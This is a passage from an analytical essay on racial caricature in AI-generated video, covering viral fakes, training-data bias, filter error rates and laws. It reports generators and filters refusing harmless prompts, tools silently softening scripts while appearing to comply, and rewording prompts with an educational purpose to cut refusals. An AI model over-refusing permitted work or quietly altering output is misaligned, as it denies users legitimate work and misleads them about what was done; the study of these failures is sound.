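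On 31 October, Fox News's website reported some of these videos as real under the headline "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". The article quoted a mother who said taxpayers were responsible for taking care of her children. According to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*, Fox then rewrote the article to say the videos appeared to be AI-generated and added an editor's note. OECD's *Fox News Spreads Misinformation After Airing Racist AI-Generated SNAP Videos* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the videos to Sora.

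People sometimes confuse the clips in the Fox article with another fake from the same week, in which an "Atlanta lady" tells a reporter that she sells her food stamps for cash. Lead Stories (2025), a fact-checking site, traced that clip to a channel that called itself "the channel of possibilities" and was open about inventing its videos. Other users had copied the clip to other platforms without a warning. Its creator could say that nobody was meant to believe it, much as a director could once say that an insult was not "willful".

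Also in October 2025, Sora 2 users were making clips of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI considered "disrespectful" and said it would block, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Unlike the food-stamp videos, these clips used the likeness of a real person. They were not necessarily racial caricatures, and AARP does not say how many used racial stereotypes.

*AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a YouTube advertisement for RiseGuide, a self-improvement app, that contained racist imagery and mocked people's accents. It also reports a complaint by Finji, a games publisher, that TikTok had run AI-generated versions of its advertisements with racist and sexist imagery. Finji said it had never approved them, and TikTok disputed parts of its account. If Finji is right, this case differs from those in which a user requests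 a caricature, because an automated system may have added it while producing variations on an ordinary advertisement.

### Training data and the image models beneath

The best evidence on where default stereotypes come from involves older models whose training data researchers could inspect. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) gave two open models, ModelScope and VideoCrafter-2, prompts describing 42 activities, such as "A person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen", and made ten videos of each activity. Three AI systems then judged the apparent ethnicity of the person in each video and mostly agreed with human judges.

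The researchers also examined WebVid, a large collection of captioned clips used to train the models. In WebVid's clips of the same activities where the team could identify an ethnicity, about 39 per cent of the people were white. The models produced white people far more often.

The paper reports each group's share as a distance from an even split among seven groups, and converts ModelScope's score to about 91 per cent white. But some of its other scores are lower than a group that never appeared would get, which is impossible. The scores are possible only if the even split covers just the groups that did appear. On that basis, about 97 per cent of the people in ModelScope's videos were white, and about 89 per cent in VideoCrafter-2's.

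The models made the imbalance in the training clips much larger. One likely reason is that developers usually run these models at settings that favour the most typical match for a prompt over variety. If the most typical baker in the data is white, a model can show a white baker nearly every time, even if most of the bakers it learned from were not.

Women slightly outnumbered men in the training clips, yet both models mostly generated men. Cai and colleagues suggest that the video models got this bias from the image models they were built on. A company that balanced its video collection could still inherit a stereotype from an earlier model trained on other images.

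Human taste also enters at a later stage. Many developers show people pairs of pictures, record which one they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use it to adjust the generator. Cai and colleagues adjusted a version of VideoCrafter-2 with three such preference models. When prompts named an ethnicity but not a gender, the share of men in the videos rose from 90 per cent to 96 per cent with one preference model and fell to 61 per cent with another.

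The effect on race was smaller than the paper suggests. After the same correction as before, the share of white people began at 89 per cent and ended between 87 and 93 per cent, depending on the preference model. With two of the three models, however, the judges recognised only white and Middle Eastern people in all 420 videos.

These results describe who appears in a video, which is different from caricature. Like the studios that dropped Mexican characters from westerns, a model that shows only white bakers leaves other people out, but it does not necessarily demean them. The study provides little direct evidence about Sora or Veo, because OpenAI and Google have not published the data needed for the same comparison.

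### What audiences contribute

Audience demand explains the food-stamp clips better than training data does. Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women* reports that one of them first appeared in July 2025 and went viral again when SNAP payments were about to stop. The news had given people a new reason to watch and share the same clip. The clip also came out before the Sora app, so its maker must have used another tool.

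User demand and training data can together produce a caricature. A user can run a neutral prompt such as "a woman complaining that her food stamps have been cut" and post only a clip in which she is Black. Judging how much the model contributed requires the prompt and the number of clips the user discarded, and users rarely publish either.

Neutral prompts can separate the two causes because they remove the user's wishes, so the results for Sora's job videos count as evidence about the model. A researcher could run the same test on the food-stamp clips without a user's history. They could give Sora 2 and Veo the sentence about the complaining woman several hundred times, count how often she was Black, and repeat the test with a woman complaining about a late train. If a model made the first woman Black much more often than the second, the stereotype would come at least partly from the model.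 WIRED, Sun and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues tested jobs, relationships and everyday activities, but none tried a scene like this.

Video models sometimes produce racial caricature because a user asks for it. Analysts at the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave 50 text prompts to current video tools and reported that the tools produced antisemitic and hateful videos. A model can only fulfil such a request if it has learned what the caricature looks like, presumably from examples or descriptions in its training data. Removing those examples might make the caricature harder to generate, but it could also leave the model unable to depict the history of such images.

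### What nobody has counted

No study described here measures how much AI-generated video is racist. The view counts come from clips that reporters noticed because they were popular. A clip with 14.2 million views could be one of twenty racist clips that month or one of twenty thousand. View counts also don't distinguish people who enjoyed a video from those who hated it or scrolled past.

Researchers could now estimate how many AI-generated TikTok posts contain racial caricature by drawing a random sample and having people judge it. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, published before Veo 3 came out, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) describe a way to collect more than 99 per cent of the posts from a chosen period, including the videos. They estimated that people posted 269 million times on the day they studied, and that at least 0.5 per cent of posts contained AI-generated material, which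 would be at least 1.3 million posts a day.

People would need to do at least part of the judging. The best of five automatic detectors that *AnimalFarm* tested missed about a quarter of the hateful animal images, so an automatic count would be too low.

The share of posts would not be enough either, because platforms choose what to show. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found AI imagery in about 25 per cent of the top TikTok search results it collected in Spain, Germany and Poland, against about 5 per cent on Instagram. These figures depend on the search terms and cover all AI imagery, most of it presumably harmless. But they suggest that AI material can be much more common in what people see than in what they post, and that platforms differ widely.

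The effect on viewers is even less certain, because the research on *The Birth of a Nation* is hard to apply to short clips. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mattea Sim and others, which found that gender-biased AI images could affect people's implicit bias. A comparable study of race would have to show some people many short clips over weeks and others none, since one clip is unlikely to change anyone much. The Fox article shows that a fake can fool a newsroom, but nobody knows how many of its readers saw the correction.

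## Can generated video be checked before anyone sees it?

OpenAI's Sora app automatically checked every clip before showing it to the person who requested it. The company closed the app in April 2026, but its published documents still describe how such a check works and how often it fails.

### Two checks on every clip

OpenAI launched the app, with a model called Sora 2, on 30 September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes one check before generation and another after it, much as the PCA read the script and later watched the film. First, classifiers (AI models that sort material into categories) examined the prompt and any picture the user had uploaded. If they flagged a violation of OpenAI's rules, Sora did not make the video. Otherwise, a second system examined the finished video's frames, a transcript of any speech and a written description of the scene. This system included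 an AI model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. If the system found a violation, it withheld the clip from the user.

McDowell explains in *Moderation in Real Time* (2026) that an output filter has to consider the whole clip, because a frame that looks harmless alone may belong to a harmful video. McDowell works for Runway, a video company preparing to release models that show a video while still generating it. Runway's filter scans the frames as they stream, in under half a second, and stops the video if it finds a problem. It checks the full clip again before the user can download or share it. Users still see part of a streamed clip before any filter can judge all of it.

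Sora's published rules said little about race. They banned videos that threatened, harassed or defamed other people, and videos meant to incite violence. The fake food-stamp clips of 2025 do not clearly break any of these rules, because the women in them don't exist, so no particular person can complain of defamation. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) gives sexual material, terrorist propaganda and the promotion of self-harm as examples of what the filters tried to block. It adds that human reviewers concentrated on the "highest-impact harms", a focus that probably left out most demeaning jokes.

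OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on a category called "Extremism/Hate" and published the results, which companies rarely do. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms have had to rely on a few classifiers for child-abuse images without knowing how accurate they were. For Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to break its rules and ran them through a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The filters blocked 96.82 per cent of the hateful or extremist videos and passed 99.11 per cent of the acceptable ones.

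OpenAI's newest image service goes through similar checks. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), 87.7 per cent of prompts written to produce hateful pictures led to a harmless picture instead. The safeguards blocked another 11.9 per cent, and 0.36 per cent produced a hateful picture that a user would have seen. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but these percentages would fit two failures in about 555, too few to measure the failure rate precisely. The results suggest that the model itself now turns most hostile requests into something acceptable, leaving less for the filters to catch. The tests used still pictures, though, and a short video also has speech and a plot.

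### Google, xAI and ByteDance

Google released its latest video model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, on 5 November 2026. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds and costs 30 per cent less, according to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026). Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can use it in the Gemini app, and free users can try some of its features in two other Google products (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). Google's general policy for generative AI bans content that facilitates hatred or hate speech. This rule is broader than those in the Sora 2 card, but the policy does not specifically mention stock types. That gap may matter more with longer clips, because Park and colleagues found more bias in picture stories than in single images.

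The clearest evidence from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concerns sexual images. Its acceptable-use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but in November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images that its Grok system had produced without people's consent. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026) reports that the states accuse SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and the social network X of weak safeguards and misleading claims. The courts have not ruled on these accusations. But if a company struggles to enforce an explicit rule about nudity, it will find a vaguer rule about demeaning a race even harder to enforce. That month SpaceX laid off most of the team working on Grok's video and image tool, about 60 people, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

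ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, makes the Seedance video models. No Film School's *OpenAI to Say Goodbye to Sora* mentions that Seedance 2.0 had "legal problems". These came mainly from Hollywood studios, which objected to clips using their characters and famous actors, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The studios could threaten to sue for copyright infringement, but people insulted by a racial caricature cannot. TikTok's rules ban hateful content, but in 2025 Media Matters still found the clips there that used monkeys to represent Black people.

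### Provenance labels

Sora clips carried an attached record of their origin in C2PA, an industry-standard format. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) said that every clip also had a visible watermark at launch. By March 2026, the company promised a visible watermark on "many" clips and an attached record on all of them.

A label lets viewers know that a scene never happened, which would have helped readers of the Fox News article about food stamps, but it doesn't make a video less insulting. Viewers already knew that the monkey videos were not real, and the videos spread despite their "Veo" mark. Researchers could still use such marks to count caricatures.

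Labels are also one of the few controls that rival companies share. OpenAI's image service now uses Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, SynthID, alongside the C2PA record. Competitors can agree much more easily on how to mark a picture than on whether it is racist. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to add any mark.

### How many clips would a filter get wrong?

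Virginia's censors examined about 1,200 films a year, ordered changes to about 4 per cent and rejected 0.3 per cent. On 2 February 2026 xAI announced that people had made 1.245 billion videos with Grok in the previous 30 days, according to TechSpot (2026). That is 41.5 million a day. At that rate, Grok's users made about as many clips in two minutes as Virginia's board examined films in 44 years.

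Nobody knows how many of those clips contained racial caricature. Suppose it was one in 1,000, and suppose that xAI used a filter with the error rates OpenAI published for hateful video:

1. Of 41.5 million clips a day, 41,500 contain caricature and about 41.46 million do not.
2. The filter misses 3.18 per cent of the caricatures, or about 1,320 clips.
3. It wrongly blocks 0.89 per cent of the other clips, or about 369,000.
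4. It correctly blocks about 40,200 caricatures, so only about one blocked clip in ten is a caricature.

The filter wrongly flags so many legitimate clips because they outnumber caricatures 999 to 1. The results for other shares of caricatures are below.

| Caricatures among clips | Caricatures missed per day | Legitimate clips blocked per day | Caricatures among blocked clips |
|---|---|---|---|
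| 1 in 10,000 | 130 | 369,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,320 | 369,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 13,200 | 366,000 | 52% |

Both error rates could be different in practice. OpenAI's test used prompts from people who were trying to get round its rules, so even the acceptable videos were probably harder to judge than ordinary clips. If the filter made a tenth as many mistakes on legitimate clips, it would wrongly block about 37,000 a day, roughly as many as the caricatures it caught. But OpenAI built its filter to detect hate and extremism, and many caricatures contain neither a slur nor a threat. If the filter missed a quarter of them, as the best detector in *AnimalFarm* did with hateful animal images, more than 10,000 caricatures a day would get through.

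The filter in this example would block about 1 per cent of all clips, a smaller share than Virginia's board cut or rejected. A wrongly blocked clip also usually harms a user less than a refused licence harmed a distributor, since the user can try again. But most of these blocks would be mistakes, whereas most of Virginia's cuts were deliberate.

Human reviewers could correct many of the filter's mistakes. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 409,000 blocked clips would take about 430 people working eight-hour shifts every day, which a large company could afford. But users would have to accept strangers looking at their private clips and wait minutes or hours for a decision. Reviewing only blocked clips would also leave in place the caricatures that the filter missed. To watch every clip once, at an assumed average of six seconds, xAI would need about 8,600 people.

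### King's estate and people without one

Sora 2 launched with firmer rules for depicting real people than for depicting racial groups. Users could not request videos of living public figures, and they could include another living person only with that person's consent. OpenAI allowed depictions of dead people unless their estates objected.

Users soon made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. In some he dreamed of chocolate chunk cookies, while others were "much more sinister", according to Tom's Guide's *Sora 2 under fire over disrespectful MLK content*. King's daughter Bernice demanded on Instagram that the videos stop. In October 2025 OpenAI paused all depictions of him and issued a joint statement with his estate. OpenAI said it had to weigh free speech against a family's right to a say in how others use a famous relative's image. Other estates could then ask OpenAI to exclude the people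 they represented.

The change came quickly but covered only King. Clips of Michael Jackson, Kobe Bryant and John F. Kennedy were circulating at the same time, and their estates had to make their own requests. King had an organisation that could speak for him, a well-known daughter and a largely sympathetic public. His estate might also have had a legal claim, since a handful of US states protect a person's likeness after death. Mexico's government had similar advantages in 1922 because it could speak for Mexicans and cost a studio money.

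A model invented the Black women in the food-stamp clips, so they had nobody to object for them. Real women whom strangers might link with the stereotype could complain, but OpenAI's opt-out would not help them because the clips did not use their faces. The family of a dead person who was never famous could in principle opt out, if they found the clip and could prove the relationship. A tribal government is in a better position because it has recognised authority over its own traditions. If users kept making false versions of a Cahuilla dance, the Cahuilla Band could write to a company on that basis. Black Americans have no government of their own. The closest equivalent is the NAACP, which got only promises from the studios in 1942.

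The opt-out also works badly for groups. OpenAI could pause videos of King because he was one person, but pausing videos of Black women would have meant that no video made with the service could show them.

### Sora closes, and the checks spread out

The PCA could rely on a few big studios and the theatres they owned. No group of companies controls generated video to that degree, and the companies producing it change quickly.

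OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, a day after it published *Creating with Sora safely*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power, which OpenAI wanted for other products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora's team had proposed a new model that would work inside ChatGPT, but the company thought it would cost too much. By then the professional version of Sora 2 ranked 19th on a public leaderboard, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Racist clips do not seem to have influenced the decision.

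The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which other companies used to access the model. OpenAI also planned to delete users' data. Copies that people posted elsewhere are still online, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's internal search tools, which could trace a video back to Sora, will work once the original clips are gone.

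OpenAI may revive Sora, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* (October 2026). 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, says OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up founded by the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora leader Bill Peebles and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. The start-up would adapt Sora for filmmakers, and OpenAI would receive shares in it. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's parameters. If it did, it could run Sora on its own computers and would probably decide for itself which of OpenAI's filters to keep. Other companies are also entering the market, as The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* shows.

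On phones, much of this traffic still depends on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores and can remove an app. Removing an app over a few caricatures would be drastic because it would affect every user, and the service could still run on a website, as Sora did.

Social platforms are the next place where video can be checked, and they can check clips from every model, including those that people made on their own computers. X alone receives about 350 million posts a day, according to Social Media Today, though only some contain video.

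Clips made with open-weight models don't have to pass through a service that checks them, but most people download the models from a hosting site, which can refuse to carry one. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes a case from June 2022, when a developer uploaded a language model trained on posts from the far-right message board 4chan. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, blocked downloads after its users protested, and other users accused it of censorship. Hugging Face could not recall copies people already had. The case was easy to judge because the model's purpose was obvious. A general video model such as Alibaba's Wan 2.1 can make a minstrel show or a cookery lesson, so a host has little reason to ban it.

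Some companies now control both how clips are made and where they are shown, somewhat as the studios did with films. Google owns a video model, YouTube and an app store, and SpaceX owns Grok and X. These companies could refuse to make a clip and also refuse to recommend a version made elsewhere.

### Checks at the model

A check at the model can stop a clip from being made, as the PCA did when it cut a scene from a script. The company that runs the model sees the prompt, which may show that a user wanted a caricature even if the finished clip is ambiguous. It can also change the model so that a neutral request for a Mexican street market stops producing dozing men in sombreros. No one later in the chain can do this, because a platform receives only the clips that users chose to post.

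The main objection is that such a check covers only one company's users. If xAI blocked minstrel figures and ByteDance didn't, people who wanted them could switch services. Stricter checks would also inconvenience millions of people who never meant to post their clips, as the 369,000 wrongly blocked videos suggest. This second objection applies less to changing the model than to filtering, because a model that stops adding stereotypes doesn't need to refuse anyone.

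### Checks at distribution

A platform sees a clip together with its caption, the account that posted it and how many people it is reaching. It could let most clips through and hold those that start to spread until a person has watched them. Reviewers could then concentrate on the few clips that will have large audiences. A caricature that its maker keeps on a phone does much less harm than one that millions of people watch.

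But platforms have commercial reasons to recommend whatever holds people's attention, and somebody has usually seen a clip before it starts to spread. OpenAI controlled both the Sora model and its feed, and said it applied stricter limits to clips in the feed. The campaign group Ekō still found that the app showed antisemitic caricatures to new teenage accounts within three hours of browsing, according to *OpenAI Sora 2* on flyingpenguin, a blog highly critical of the company. Ekō's researchers did not search for the clips, so the app must have recommended them. The test doesn't show how common such clips were, but it does show that a company can control both the model and the feed and still recommend them to teenagers.

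### A shared industry standard

Companies could agree on what counts as racial caricature, test their filters on the same videos and publish the error rates. No company would then lose customers by being stricter than its rivals, the problem the PCA solved for the studios. Smaller companies could use the shared tests instead of building their own, and outsiders could compare services. Competitors' shared use of SynthID and C2PA suggests that they can cooperate on the technical parts.

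The Production Code is also the main argument against a shared standard. It led the whole industry to overlook the same problems, removing slurs but leaving the servant roles alone. Companies would probably agree most easily on a list of forbidden words and symbols, which would be easy to check but would miss the food-stamp clips. The studios could also use their theatres to punish a company that ignored the rules, and the companies making video models would have no equivalent.

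An agreement to publish error rates would be more modest and carry less of this risk. Companies could keep different rules, and people outside the companies, including those the caricatures portray, could help choose the test videos and judge the results.

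## Do filters against racism also block work about racism?

Virginia's censors used a rule against racial "friction" to cut Oscar Micheaux's films about racism while *The Birth of a Nation* kept playing. Companies now write their rules to stop hatred of minorities, which is a better aim, but their filters still block legitimate material about race, more for some groups than for others. Most measurements of this come from written posts and still images. OpenAI did not report how many of the acceptable videos in its test of Sora 2's filters dealt with racism.

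### Posts

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial services that websites use to detect hate speech. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each run one, and the fifth, Perspective, belongs to Google's parent company. Human annotators had already labelled the test posts, so the researchers could count the harmless ones each service flagged and the hateful ones it missed.

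On 14,000 short posts with explicit language, the services wrongly flagged between 41 and 77 per cent of the harmless ones. On 7,800 mostly machine-written sentences that express prejudice indirectly, the range was 1 to 39 per cent. Perspective wrongly flagged the fewest, but it missed 75 per cent of the hateful sentences.

In tests that Hartmann and colleagues ran in 2024, the services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They also flagged too many replies that challenged hatred, and too much harmless material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. Google's service flagged 385 sentences in a set of 400 about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. The services may have improved since.

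Newer filters use language models that apply a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post reclaimed the word, for example as an expression of pride, or used it as an insult. Across all the posts, the models' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the slur against Black people, nearly every score was below zero, and the best was 0.04. One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

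The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the models had only the text. But a real filter usually lacks information about the author too.

Telling the filter who is speaking may backfire. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that language models' evasive replies were concentrated in the tests that explicitly stated a user's identity. Chance and Chang tried adding definitions instead. Telling Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed made it more lenient towards both reclaimed slurs and insults. Its overall score improved, mainly because it had been flagging too much, but it also became more likely to miss real abuse.

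### Pictures

In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave image models 1,831 neutral prompts, three times each. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of all requests and 44.0 per cent of those about race, a category that includes many nationalities. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3 per cent.

Nano Banana 2 refused "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook" all three times. It also refused a prompt about a bartender. The prompts came from recorded stereotypes, and some are awkwardly worded, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals. The refusals did not remove stereotypes from the pictures the model did produce, which scored 3.16 on a five-point scale of stereotyping, not far below GPT Image 2's 3.49.

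Google was not the stricter company in every study. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked models to alter photographs of people, and Google's Gemini refused much less often than OpenAI's GPT. GPT refused more often when the requested identity included "gay" than when it included "straight", and it sometimes gave different answers to the same request.

An older test, *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers violence, which matters because a film about lynching has to show or suggest a killing. It included harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger. FLUX1.1-Pro, on its lowest tolerance setting, refused 86.5 per cent of the harmless violence prompts, while the other four systems refused between 1.5 and 34 per cent. Refusals in the "discrimination" category ranged from none to 34.5 per cent, but those prompts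 described absurd scenes, such as a Buddhist monk running into a brick wall, so the results provide little evidence about serious work on racism.

Refusals also vary with subject and language. According to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 72 per cent of political prompts in Chinese about China, but under 17 per cent of those for English-speaking countries. The company's newer GPT-Image refused less overall. Most of its refusals were for prompts about policing and crime, immigration and politics, the subjects of much present-day work about racism.

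### What a filter has to work with

A burning cross appears both in Klan propaganda and in films against the Klan. Telling them apart often depends on knowing who made the film, what happens before and after the cross burns, and whom the audience is meant to side with. A filter compares words and pixels with patterns from its training examples, but a generated clip lasting a few seconds contains very little of this context.

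Researchers draw the line between safe and unsafe in their examples. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) uses paired prompts in which tourists photographing an empty gibbet cage are safe and a historical depiction of a person dying in one is unsafe. Ohio's censors drew almost the same line in *Laughter in Hell*, when they kept the rope and cut the hanging. That line makes sense for a service that wants to avoid gore, but it also means that a film can show the equipment used in a lynching and not the lynching itself.

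Some filters first use an AI model to describe the scene in words, as Sora's did. *VISTA* (2026) found that two of six models often declined to describe people, at rates that differed by race. One declined to describe 65 per cent of Asian people, 58 per cent of white people, 54 per cent of Black people and 49 per cent of Middle Eastern people. A filter relying on such a model would work better for some groups than for others.

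Material can also disappear before a model is trained. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that rewrites disturbing web pages so that a language model can learn from them safely. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and explained that the victims were Black and that people bought such cards as souvenirs. The rewritten page begins with a child asking a parent about a picture of "some people hanging from trees". The parent mentions racism, but the opening of the conversation leaves out Duluth, the date and the race of the victims. A model that learned only from such pages would be poor at helping with a historical film.

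Users may not notice what a filter removes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that chatbots sometimes removed sensitive passages or replaced them with a "neutral" summary while appearing to do what the user had asked. Cinema-goers in Richmond, by contrast, could see the jump where a scene was missing.

### Three scenes under three rules

Suppose that a video service receives requests for these scenes:

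- **Documentary:** A white mob hangs a Black man in 1920, and onlookers pose beside the body for a photographer.
- **Satire:** A white director orders a Black actor to black up and grin for a minstrel show, and the director is the butt of the joke.
- **Caricature:** A grinning minstrel figure steals a watermelon and runs away.

| Scene | "May cause racial friction" | "No demeaning depiction of a race" | Purpose and target |
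|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | Block | Probably block | Allow |
| Satire | Probably block | Block | Allow |
| Caricature | Allow, as Virginia applied the rule | Block | Block |

The friction rule depends on predicting how the audience will react. Virginia's censors considered only white reactions, so they would have passed the caricature and stopped the documentary. They probably would have stopped the satire too, because it makes a white man look bad. A company that counted everybody's anger would have to block all three scenes.

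A ban on demeaning depictions stops the caricature, but it can also block the satire and the documentary because it judges only what is on the screen. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) examines OpenAI's early rules for its DALL-E image service, which came close to such a ban. The rules barred "negative stereotypes" and the "suffering or humiliation of others", with no exception for purpose. The satire contains a stereotype and the documentary shows suffering, so both would break these rules.

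The third rule depends on a scene's purpose and whom it attacks. *SafeEditor* (2025) uses a policy of this kind, which bans visual insults "intended to demean" but allows material for education or critique if it clearly doesn't endorse the hatred. The third rule gives the best answers in the table, but the filter needs evidence of purpose, and a user can add "for a documentary" to any prompt. Cheng and colleagues found that rewording harmless prompts about illegal activities, sometimes by adding an educational purpose, cut refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT from 74 to 3 per cent, though it also changed the meaning of more than half of the prompts. Similar rewording would presumably help some harmful requests get through.

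Satire is the hardest of the three scenes to protect. Somebody can crop out the director and post only the actor in blackface, and some viewers will enjoy the minstrel show for its own sake. Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) complained that moderation kept them away from their chosen subjects. One said that writers already moderate themselves and would not use the bad material.

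Writing a better rule does not ensure that a filter follows it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested one set of images against five written policies, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from none to 59 per cent. Existing filters did much worse on policies they had not been trained on. The paper's own filter did better on new policies, but on a separate test it scored only 51 out of 100 for hateful images, against 89 for sexual ones. A company that adopted the third rule would have to train and test its filter on that rule, and would still need people to judge cases like the satire.

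### Gemini's soldiers of 1943

A system can also get race wrong by adding diversity where it is historically inaccurate. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced women and people of colour in Nazi uniform when asked for a German soldier of 1943, and women when asked for eighteenth-century US senators. News outlets also reported that Gemini refused to draw white people while accepting similar prompts for other groups.

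Google paused Gemini's images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, said the company had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where that was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become far too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

That August, Google let paying users generate people again with a newer model, Imagen 3. Google did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people, pictures of children or very violent scenes. These changes reduced the risk of another scandal, but the limit on violence could also block images for a documentary about lynching.

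The pictures of a racially mixed Nazi army were historically wrong, and they also hid who was excluded from that army and why. Jason Joy's proposal to make one of the hanged men in *Laughter in Hell* white would have hidden racism in the same way.

A better check would compare a model's pictures with the facts for each prompt. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the races in generated images with population figures for particular places, jobs and surnames. The results varied notably between the three models tested, including Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and between types of prompt. Researchers could use historical records in the same way to check generated images of the past.

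### Showrunner's polite rewrites

Showrunner, which Fable Studio launched in 2025, turns users' scripts into short animated scenes. Vanlee and De Baere (2026), in *What If We Ran Our Own Show?*, spent three weeks testing it with scripts that used well-known stereotypes. It never refused a request. Instead, it rewrote the scene without warning the user. When they asked for Kim Kardashian and Michelle Obama fighting over whether white or Black men were more handsome, they got a calm discussion.

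In another test, the researchers gave Showrunner a script in which Barack and Michelle Obama craved watermelon and chicken, foods that racist stereotypes associate with Black Americans. Showrunner followed the script. When the researchers replaced Michelle Obama with Joe Biden, Showrunner added lines about "soul food" and embracing one's roots.

Vanlee and De Baere argue that the tool fails to distinguish scenes that show racism from racist scenes. Its output becomes cautious when a white and a Black character appear together, which makes it hard to show one insulting the other. They warn that such models risk "depriving us of stories about harm and discrimination". Micheaux could hardly have made *Within Our Gates* under that restriction. Hollywood's reviewers also softened scripts, but they told the studio what they wanted changed.

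The evidence for this argument is weak. The study describes individual clips and doesn't report how many times it repeated each run, so the difference between the Obama and Biden scenes could be chance. Also, a good filter should consider who is speaking. Showrunner's fault was using that information to soften the scene, regardless of whom the joke targeted.

The main reply is that models with weak filters do more harm. Vanlee and De Baere themselves call Showrunner's attempt to prevent abuse "commendable", and they cite the sexual images of women that users made with xAI's Grok. In the tests for *AnimalFarm*, image models produced hateful pictures for 88 per cent of the requests. A comedian can still film a sketch that a model refuses to generate, but the people a caricature mocks have no such alternative. Over-blocking by a generator is therefore less serious than over-blocking by a social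 platform, which could also remove the filmed version.

That is a good argument for having filters, but it doesn't justify every increase in strictness. Cheng and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT and through OpenAI's service for developers, and suspected that the ChatGPT version had stricter filters. The ChatGPT version responded safely to 82.5 per cent of harmful prompts, against 67.4 per cent for the developers' version, but it also refused 51.7 per cent of harmless prompts, against 18.5 per cent. On these prompts, which were chosen to be difficult, the increase in refusals of harmless requests was more than twice the gain in safety. Those refusals would matter more in ordinary use, when most requests are harmless.

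## What can the law require today, and what appeal do people have?

An American state that ordered video companies to block racial caricature would almost certainly lose in court. The European Union requires labels on some generated video and has rules against illegal hatred on platforms, while China and Singapore give officials wider powers. When a company wrongly refuses a user's prompt, none of these four jurisdictions gives the user the protection that American film exhibitors won in 1965.

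### Why an American ban would fail

A ban on demeaning depictions of a race restricts speech because of its content. To defend it under strict scrutiny, a state would have to show that it has a compelling reason for the ban and that the ban is no broader than that reason requires, which states rarely manage to do. The alternative would be to show that racist video belongs to one of the few kinds of speech the First Amendment does not protect, such as obscenity, defamation, fraud and true threats.

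Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, found no legal category that would cover AI-generated attacks on a racial group. American law has no exception for hate speech, and courts now treat the *Beauharnais* decision, which let Illinois punish a racist leaflet, as an anomaly. It does have an exception for "fighting words", personal insults likely to start a fight on the spot, but the Supreme Court has not relied on it to uphold a conviction since 1942. That exception also requires something close to a face-to-face confrontation, so it does not cover a clip in a feed.

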